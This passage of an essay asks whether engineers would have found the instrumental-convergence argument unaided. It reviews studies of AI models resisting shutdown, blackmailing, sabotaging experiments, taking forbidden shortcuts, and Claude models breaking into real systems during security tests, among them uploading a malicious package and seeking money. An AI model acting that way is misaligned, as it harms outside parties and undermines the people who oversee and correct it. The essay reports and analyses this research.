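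In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to make their tests less theatrical by giving ten models seven ordinary computing jobs, such as keeping a cloud service within its budget. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut. The paper cites Bostrom and Omohundro for the idea behind the test, and lists Krakovna and Kramar's theorem among the formal work that supports asking the question.

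Other recent studies started the same way. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) traces its hypothesis to Omohundro and Bostrom. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) measures whether a short added instruction makes the behavior more or less common. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) "actively look for substantial agentic misalignment". In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment it objected to in 11 of 20 runs. The other 11 models did so in 1 of their 220 combined runs. The researchers warned against ranking models by these rates, because they had adjusted the scenario until some models failed.

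*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies and rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that it points toward the behavior but has serious limitations. No study scored highly on whether its results would carry over to real use. The review took its list of dangerous properties, including self-preservation, from earlier accounts of how people might lose control of AI, so the reviewers, like many of the experimenters, looked for behavior that the theory had already described.

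These studies can show whether the prediction holds for current models, but they aren't evidence that engineers who had never heard it would have run the same tests.

### Were the instructions just unclear?

In July 2025, Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* offered a simpler explanation of Palisade's result. The researchers built a similar test and counted Gemini 2.5 Pro as compliant only if it immediately asked for the problem that would shut it down. It did so 7% of the time. When they warned it that it might receive a shutdown message and must comply, the rate rose to 84%.

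The model still had conflicting instructions to solve the problems and to accept shutdown. Its written reasoning showed it trying to finish the problems or save its progress. The researchers then told it that accepting shutdown took priority over everything else, and it complied in all 1,000 runs. It also complied every time when they added that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs of each version.

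Gemini also often responded as if the shutdown message might be part of a puzzle. In the comments on the post, one of the researchers compared Gemini to an escape room player who is told that picking up the key will end the game. The player might reasonably take the warning as part of the game.

Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, with less success. According to Thorstad, an instruction to allow shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. The strictest wording reduced Grok 4's resistance to 2%. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* instead reports that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97% under stricter wording. Palisade varied both the instruction's placement and its wording, which may explain the difference.

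Palisade replied that neither unclear instructions nor survival behavior could be the whole explanation. It thought reinforcement learning had probably taught some models to put finishing a task ahead of following instructions. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording in its own test and found it less effective than DeepMind's wording, which suggests that the models are very sensitive to phrasing. DeepMind granted that neither set of results rules out a mild preference for self-preservation.

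Google DeepMind's explanation is more compatible with instrumental convergence than it appears. The company's results count against an innate "survival drive" like the one Hogan gave his fictional machine, but instrumental convergence doesn't require one. A model that resists shutdown because it hasn't finished its math problems is behaving like Omohundro's chess robot. One commenter made this point, arguing that the model had followed the logic of instrumental convergence but prioritized explicit instructions once it had them. Another participant replied that this was only "narrow" instrumental convergence, which depends on the task, and that the test gave no evidence of a general tendency to self-preservation.

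When the shutdown instruction arrived after the models had submitted their answers, all three complied every time. Yudkowsky's 2001 exception for goals that a machine can permanently complete predicts this, but the models would also have complied if they were simply obeying instructions.

The test therefore supports a single-case argument at most. Thorstad adds that it involved no serious harm and that only one of the 13 models kept resisting much after clearer instructions. An engineer without the theory might have stopped investigating at that point, because rewriting the prompt solved the problem. The theory had some influence even on Google DeepMind's follow-up. The researchers thanked Rohin Shah, a coauthor of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, for suggesting it.

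### Were the models imitating stories?

Unclear instructions don't easily explain Anthropic's blackmail result, since a commenter on the Google DeepMind post noted that models in Anthropic's study seemed to resist shutdown even without a specific goal. Anthropic later traced the behavior to "internet text that portrays AI as evil" (Euronews, 2026).

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the reasoning. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of conversations rather than tasks in which the model acts on its own. When given the blackmail scenario, the model apparently treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories do. The researchers trained a model on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about AIs that behave well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't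 about blackmail. The improvement also persisted through reinforcement learning, which counts against Palisade's explanation, at least for Claude.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the influence of such text directly. They trained small language models from scratch, changing only what the training text contained about AI. They then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions. The bad action was always useful for many goals, such as avoiding shutdown. They cite Bostrom's 2012 paper for this criterion.

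| Training text | Bad choices, topics in the added text | Bad choices, other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

A model that guessed would choose badly 50% of the time, so the ordinary model's 45% doesn't show much of an inclination to misbehave. Extra text about bad behavior made only a small difference on the topics it covered and none on others, while text about good behavior had a large effect. Stories can clearly influence a model, but this experiment doesn't show that they account for most of the behavior seen in larger models.

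It is hard to judge from any of these tests whether the theory was needed, because models learn from text that includes AI safety research and science fiction. A model that resists shutdown may be repeating Omohundro's prediction instead of confirming it independently. If nobody had made the argument, the training text would still have included stories about HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but it would have contained less about machines that resist shutdown, and engineers might have had fewer such failures to notice.

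However, imitation poorly explains the results in *Instrumental Choices*. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues varied the conditions of each job, with 210 runs for each version.

| Condition | Runs in which the model took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 1.9% |
| Same, but success is critical | 1.9% |
| Same, with success critical and existential language | 1.4% |
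| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 17.6% |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 0.5% |

More dramatic language didn't make the models take the shortcut more often, as it should have if they were acting out a drama. They took it when it helped with the job, and in most of the 86 cases they had tried the official procedure first. This looks like reasoning about means to an end, but many of the cases involved ordinary shortcuts, such as taking money from another team's budget. The researchers acknowledged that the results don't by themselves confirm instrumental convergence.

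Research on models that protect other models is harder to interpret. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models from being* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team found almost no scheming or sabotage for self-preservation once its prompts no longer stressed the goal's importance. Dawn Song's team at Berkeley and Santa Cruz found models protecting one another from shutdown, and she told Fortune that her team's prompts contained no such language. Saving another model doesn't obviously help with the task, so imitation may explain this behavior better than instrumental reasoning.

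### Failures nobody was looking for

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models were doing an exercise called capture the flag, in which they had to find a secret stored on a target machine. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the tests and left the connection open.

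In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. Earlier, the model had tried to find cryptocurrency, though nobody had asked it to get money, to pay for a phone number it needed to open an email account. This is a small example of an AI system seeking resources for a task unrelated to money, in a test that wasn't designed to detect such behavior.

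In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. By September, after further investigation, it had concluded that the models tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and that they pursued the task recklessly. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

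The incidents match only part of the older argument. The models pursued no goal beyond the exercise, and in some cases they tried to stop. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done or evade oversight. It described the problem as biased reasoning and recklessness, and did not invoke instrumental convergence in its summary of the findings.

Two other cases also arose outside the tests for self-preservation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a security test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5, this time deliberately given internet access, took unauthorized actions online. Lynch and colleagues describe an AI agent that offered code to a public software project and, after a volunteer rejected the code, published a personal attack on him to change his mind.

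Even failures that nobody tried to elicit can go unnoticed until somebody searches for them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared nine days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It did not find a fourth, from January, until August. Its testing before release had given no warning of misbehavior this severe, although system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, had described milder forms. In a business simulation, for example, Claude Fable 5 had called price-fixing unethical and then talked itself into doing it.

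### Would an engineer have generalized?

By mid-2026, an engineer with no theory would have had useful evidence, because models had overstepped while solving math problems, managing budgets and doing security exercises. The engineer might have compared these cases and noticed that the models kept seeking whatever helped, even though their final goals differed. Changing the conditions one at a time, as Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues did, would have strengthened the suspicion and left only a short step to the general argument.

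But each failure could also be explained and fixed on its own. Engineers could clarify the instructions, disconnect the test from the internet or add better examples to the training data. In a follow-up to *Instrumental Choices*, two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official procedure was blocked, and a reminder of the policy reduced this to four. When fixes work this well, people have less reason to ask whether the failures have a common cause.

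Partial fixes might have prompted that question. Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model on scenarios like the blackmail test could nearly eliminate blackmail without making the model behave well in unfamiliar situations. They concluded that the blackmail was a symptom of a much broader failure, but they attributed that failure to gaps in safety training rather than to the incentives that most goals create. The evidence supports either conclusion, and theirs was more useful for improving Anthropic's next model.

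Engineers learning from incidents would also have discovered some means sooner than others. In the security incidents, models sought access and money, but none resisted being switched off or protected its goals. Engineers who learned only from those incidents would have had reason to limit what models can access, but little reason to design them to accept correction.

The lesson would have come late in any case. The earliest of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, almost 25 years after Yudkowsky published the general argument and more than 18 years after Omohundro's first talk on it. By then, models were working on these exercises for 10 to 34 hours at a stretch. Engineers could have noticed something sooner, since even a simple learning system can learn to avoid interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot, but the robot was hypothetical and they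 already knew the argument.

Waiting for experiments would also have made their results harder to interpret. Palisade Research points out that a model might behave well because it shares people's values or because it detects that it is being tested. Gemini already treated many of the shutdown tests in 2025 as possible tricks. An engineer who had never considered why a machine might try to pass a test would have had less reason to doubt a good result.

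## Would a field led by engineers have missed the argument?

A field led by engineers would probably have found the argument for instrumental convergence sooner or later. It is less certain that engineers would have done much about it before their own systems began to misbehave. People who say that engineers would have "missed" the argument could mean any of three things:

- Engineers would never have thought of it.
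- They would have known it but not acted on it.
- They would have acted on it, but years later than the people around the Singularity Institute did.

### Who makes the claim?

Hardly anyone seems to have explicitly defended the claim about engineers in print. The closest is a broader claim by Yudkowsky (2022) about everyone except himself. *AGI Ruin* lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would kill everyone. Yudkowsky wrote that he had figured this out "using the null string as input", a programmer's way of saying that nobody had argued him into it. He had little hope for researchers who had waited for a persuasive argument. He also didn't expect much from geniuses hired from fields where results are quickly and clearly right or wrong, because they probably wouldn't know where the real difficulties were.

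That last remark applies most directly to engineers, who can usually test what they build. The strongest form of the claim is that engineering improves through failure, and that this problem may not allow for it. When a bridge falls, designers learn why. Operators learn nothing about resistance from a machine too weak to resist them, and they may get no second attempt with one that is strong enough. Somebody therefore has to foresee the danger by reasoning alone, which engineers have good professional reasons to distrust.

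Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, accepted much of this. He wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that people usually solve technical problems by fixing failures. But he thought companies could probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, so they wouldn't have to solve it until it was too late. He also thought people tend to shift their attention toward risks that seem "more realistic and less sci fi".

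Christiano disagreed that the list showed how few people could contribute. He argued that it mostly collected points others had already made, and that his own organization had described at least ten similar difficulties, about half of them missing from Yudkowsky's list. He also expected researchers to learn a lot from experiments before the decisive moment. Another researcher replied that he and three colleagues had together already published every core technical idea on the list. These replies show that others can do this work, but not that they would have started without Yudkowsky, because they were all writing in a field he had helped create.

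The "null string" is also hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's own history. He spent the late 1990s arguing that people should build powerful AI as fast as possible, and he heard Minsky's version of the resource argument in 2000. He later amended the phrase to a "nearly empty string" and named five people from whose work he had learned that the subject was important. They included the roboticist Hans Moravec, the engineer Drexler, and Vinge, who taught computer science. So people with technical training had pointed him toward the problem, even if none of them gave him the argument.

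Recent histories cover Yudkowsky's influence more than what would have happened without him. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces modern alignment research to his work and credits Bostrom and Russell with bringing the subject to mainstream researchers. It also reports that many of today's most prominent researchers call his writing formative in their decision to join the field. That is good evidence of his influence, but some of them might otherwise have joined later for another reason.

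*The counterfactual quiet AGI timeline*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines a history in which Yudkowsky never talked to Bostrom or to the future heads of DeepMind and OpenAI, Geoffrey Hinton and Russell were never worried, and nobody took AGI seriously outside science fiction. The story can't show whether engineers would have seen the danger, because it starts by removing the concern of two computer scientists, Hinton and Russell. One critic guessed, without much evidence, that a world without Yudkowsky and Bostrom would look much like ours by 2025. The reply, which had little more evidence behind it, was that this assumes technologists pay attention to risk, or that they would adopt ideas that had taken a decade of debate to develop.

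Others think the founders mattered mostly for the quality of the work. In *evalu's shortform*, evalu says people would still have taken up AI safety without the founders, but many would have followed whatever was catchy or suited their allies. Dai lists influences of Yudkowsky's that seem harmful in *Some of Eliezer's founder effects on the AI alignment/x-safety field*, and both writers could be right.

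### What might an engineer overlook?

Engineers have long fitted machines with off-switches, so they do think about shutdown, but they usually treat the switch as a part that may fail. If a switch fails once in 1,000 uses, adding a second that fails independently reduces the risk to one in a million, and adding a third reduces it to one in a billion.

The calculation no longer holds if the machine has reason to disable the switches and is able to, because one cause then defeats all three. Adding a fourth switch helps very little. Tests also become less informative, since ten thousand successful shutdowns in a laboratory show that the contacts aren't worn but don't show that the machine will comply elsewhere. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), parts of software safety engineering apply to AI, but those methods are not enough on their own.

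Engineers who design secure computer systems, though, think in terms of an intelligent opponent rather than worn parts, and they assume that opponent will look for any weakness they leave. They would only have to take one more step and regard the machine itself as a possible opponent. Yudkowsky suspected that his knack for noticing such problems was related to "security mindset", a phrase from computer security. If he is right, some engineers already learn the habit of thought that leads to the argument as part of their work.

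### What did engineers put on their own agenda?

The best-known agenda by working machine learning researchers appeared in 2016. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out five problems that they thought were ready for experiments. Three of the six authors worked at Google Brain, and the others at Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI. They illustrated each problem with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

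- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: the robot gets a reward when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot has to tell a stray candy wrapper from a stray cellphone, though people can check its judgment only occasionally.
- Safe exploration: the robot should experiment with mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
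- Distributional shift: the robot learned its habits in an office, and they are dangerous on a factory floor.

None of these is about a machine that resists shutdown, protects its goals or gathers resources. Someone who had never heard of instrumental convergence could have written the whole list. Amodei and colleagues spend about a sentence on shutdown, in their discussion of side effects, where they suggest that a robot that cooperates with a person to learn their goals might not stop that person from turning it off. They call shutdown "an interesting problem in its own right" and refer readers to the off-switch game and the work on interruptible agents.

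Amodei and colleagues came closer to the argument when they discussed influence. They preferred that a robot not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it never meant to use the water there. To discourage this, they considered penalizing agents for having too much empowerment, which the Hertfordshire group had wanted agents to maximize.

They saw at once that the simple version would fail. A button that cuts power to a million homes gives an agent only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or not. If somebody writes down everything an agent does, the agent has maximum empowerment, even if it affects nothing else. An agent penalized for having options might smash a vase to remove the option of smashing it later.

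All of this treats influence as an opportunity for accidents. Amodei and colleagues took the first step of the general argument when they remarked that a position of influence "might be convenient" for the agent, but they didn't add that it would be convenient for almost any task.

The examples of reward hacking in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" come even closer to the argument for instrumental convergence. A cleaning robot might hide when people are around so that they can't tell it about new kinds of mess. If a person's approval determines an agent's reward, the agent may have an incentive to coerce or harm that person. A capable agent might also recognize a "trip wire", a weakness that designers plant to catch cheating, and do its damage elsewhere. These are arguments from incentives, and the one about coercion applies to any task with a human judge.

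Amodei and colleagues also argued that many bad objectives have general causes, such as goals that a machine can observe only in part, and that researchers should attack those causes rather than treat each bad objective as one designer's mistake. Engineers can therefore move from single failures to a general explanation. But their explanation concerned mistakes in writing down the goal, whereas instrumental convergence predicts trouble from most goals, including many that designers wrote down exactly as they intended.

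The paper can't show what engineers would have done without the argument, because these engineers knew it. They cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter and Armstrong's *Utility indifference*, and they wanted more realistic versions of Ring and Orseau's delusion box. They didn't cite Omohundro or the "Corrigibility" paper, but that means little because they cited so much related work. They thanked Orseau and Krakovna for detailed feedback, and the Future of Life Institute helped fund co-author Christiano.

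"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was written by six capable engineers who knew the argument, yet it leaves the argument almost entirely aside. It explains that public discussion had dwelt on extreme scenarios such as superintelligence, which could lead to speculation that lacked precision, and it describes MIRI's work as more philosophical than its own. This may support the claim that engineers would know the argument and not act on it, but there is also a more charitable explanation. Two papers on shutdown had just appeared, so there was less need to cover it, and a list meant to win over skeptical colleagues had good reason to begin with everyday accidents, such as a robot knocking over a vase.

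Engineers also took up the subject before long. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduced a set of small test environments, mentions that OpenAI Gym, a collection of tasks for learning programs, already included some on interruptibility. Those tasks were very simple, and all involved balancing a pole on a cart.

A 1994 proposal is a fairer test because it came six years before the institute existed. In what they called "a call to arms", the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni asked their field to formalize Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, that a robot must not harm people. According to Amodei and colleagues, they dealt mainly with programs that plan a series of steps toward a goal. So computer scientists could propose a safety agenda without the institute's help. By that description, though, the proposal covered the harm a machine might do and not its reasons for resisting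 correction. It also did not lead to a large research effort, since Amodei and colleagues were still explaining 22 years later why such problems had received "so little study".

They also pointed to engineers who had proved mathematically that the US government's aircraft collision avoidance system behaves as specified. Those engineers had done little with machine learning, where such proofs were often infeasible. Left to itself, an engineering field would probably have produced more work on limiting side effects and more proofs about systems simple enough to allow them.

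### The show of hands in Memphis

Omohundro described more alarming evidence in *AI and the Future of Human Morality*, a talk he gave on March 19, 2008. A few weeks earlier, about 130 scientists had attended the AGI-08 conference in Memphis. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis asked the audience there to suppose that AGI would probably cause human extinction, then asked how many thought that researchers should still "proceed full speed ahead". Omohundro expected no one to raise a hand, but he saw half the audience do so.

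This is one man's impression of a show of hands, which nobody seems to have counted. The audience was also unusual, since its members had come to Memphis because they wanted to build such machines. Some may have been joking, and others may have welcomed machines as humanity's successors. Moravec, for example, had written that intelligent machines could be seen as "children of our minds", according to *Timeline of AI safety*, a reference page on the history of the field.

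De Garis told the voters to assume the danger, so even at face value the vote measured what they would do about it, not whether engineers could find the argument. It is evidence for the claim that engineers might know about the danger and not act. Omohundro took it that way and called for more awareness of morality among AI researchers.

But the attitude wasn't unique to engineers. In 1999 Yudkowsky would probably have raised his hand too. Half the audience in Memphis didn't raise their hands, and some of those who did may have changed their minds later, as Yudkowsky did.

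### Would someone else have thought of it?

Research on multiple discovery gives a general reason to doubt that any idea depends on one person. Ogburn and Thomas's 1922 paper "Are Inventions Inevitable?" lists discoveries that different people made independently, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). In 1961, Merton reported on 264 such discoveries that he had examined closely, of which 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three.

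A simple model turns those counts into a rough estimate. Suppose that many people each have a small, independent chance of finding a given idea, and that on average μ of them succeed. The number of discoverers then follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution, in which ideas with three discoverers are μ/3 times as common as ideas with two. Merton's figures give 51/179, or about 0.28, so μ is about 0.85. If one discoverer had never been born, the chance that at least one other person would have found the idea is

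1 − e^(−0.85) ≈ 57%.

The true figure may well be higher, because people stop looking for an idea once somebody has published it. On this estimate, someone else would have come up with most ideas, but far from all of them.

In the same model, with μ at 0.85, nobody finds 43% of the ideas that could have been found. Those ideas can't appear on anyone's list, so a historian who studies only successful ideas will overestimate how often ideas succeed.

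Subjects also vary widely around the average. Many mathematicians were working on tangents and areas before Newton, but hardly anyone before 2000 was asking what goals a very capable machine would have. If a tenth as many people are looking, μ falls to 0.085 and the chance of another discoverer falls to 8%. If ten times as many are looking, the chance rises above 99.9%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that an engineering field would have become much more likely to find the argument as it grew.

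For this idea, the history is more encouraging than the model. Omohundro probably worked out the core of the argument independently within six years of Yudkowsky, and Minsky had made it for single cases before either of them. All three worked on AI. Philosophers had known since Hobbes that power serves many ends, but they applied the point to machines no sooner than computer scientists did. Yudkowsky had trained as neither a philosopher nor a computer scientist. So there was no neat division between engineers who missed the argument and philosophers who saw it.

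Someone could worry about AI independently without arriving at the argument, though. The legal scholar Richard Posner discussed the danger at some length in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, and appears to have done so independently of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, according to a MIRI post quoted in *Timeline of AI safety*. But he feared that machines would become self-aware, reconsider their goals and refuse to take orders from "a dumber species", whereas in the argument for instrumental convergence a machine resists because it keeps its goals.

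Recognizing a good argument is easier than inventing one. One researcher who replied to *AGI Ruin* wrote that the case for AI risk seemed obviously correct once he looked at it, but that he would never have looked if somebody hadn't pointed it out. In the discussion under *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, another participant said he couldn't have produced all of Christiano's arguments, but agreed with them when he read them. A field therefore needs only one or two people who can come up with such arguments themselves, and some way for the rest to hear them.

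### The idea, the money or the machines

For a long time, the rest of the field either did not hear the argument or did not act on it. In the 1970 article that includes his story about the off-switch, Good proposed an association to study what superintelligent machines would mean for people. The Singularity Institute opened 30 years later. One reply to *AGI Ruin* suggested that the early writers had treated machine takeover as a stage in the evolution of the cosmos, and that planning to prevent it would have also taken a different kind of boldness.

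One student read Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* in 1994 and came away worried about an AI takeover. He assumed that plenty of smarter people would be working on it, and went into applied cryptography. Many engineers may well have made similar decisions. People can know about a danger and still neglect it when no employer, journal or colleague treats it as work.

The institute supplied some of what was missing. *Timeline of AI safety* names the investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as key early funders. But an institution was evidently not enough either, since a decade of argument, money and conferences brought in few mainstream researchers. Russell wrote that those asking the question in 2010 were still mostly outsiders.

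Neural networks began to improve very quickly from 2012, and Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Burden and colleagues call both a rallying cry for talent and funding. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, made AI safety a focus area in 2016, and in 2017 it gave $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI. By then most of that money was going to engineers. We can't tell from the dates alone whether the book or the progress in neural networks mattered more.

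Amodei and colleagues offered two observations that might explain why so few people had studied side effects or cheating by AI agents. They wrote that side effects are much more likely in a complicated environment, and that an agent may need to be quite sophisticated before it can cheat dangerously. On that account, engineers had been waiting for systems that could fail in these ways, and would have started studying the problems at about the same time with or without the institute.

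That seems right for most of the 2016 list. A company can't sell software for running a power grid if it keeps causing blackouts, so it has a commercial reason to work on side effects and unfamiliar conditions. It has much less reason to study a machine that would resist correction if it were more powerful, because its current product works and its customers are happy. This is Christiano's worry about valuable products, and it applies to shutdown more than to anything on that list.

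The dates of the shutdown research fit this. Armstrong made his proposal in 2010, two years before neural networks took off, in response to arguments about future systems. Without those arguments, the obvious reason to start would have been accidents like those developers began to report in 2026. Someone might well have started sooner, since far more people were thinking about what AI systems would do by the early 2020s. But a delay of several years seems likely, and the claim that engineers would have been late is hard to refute for this one problem.
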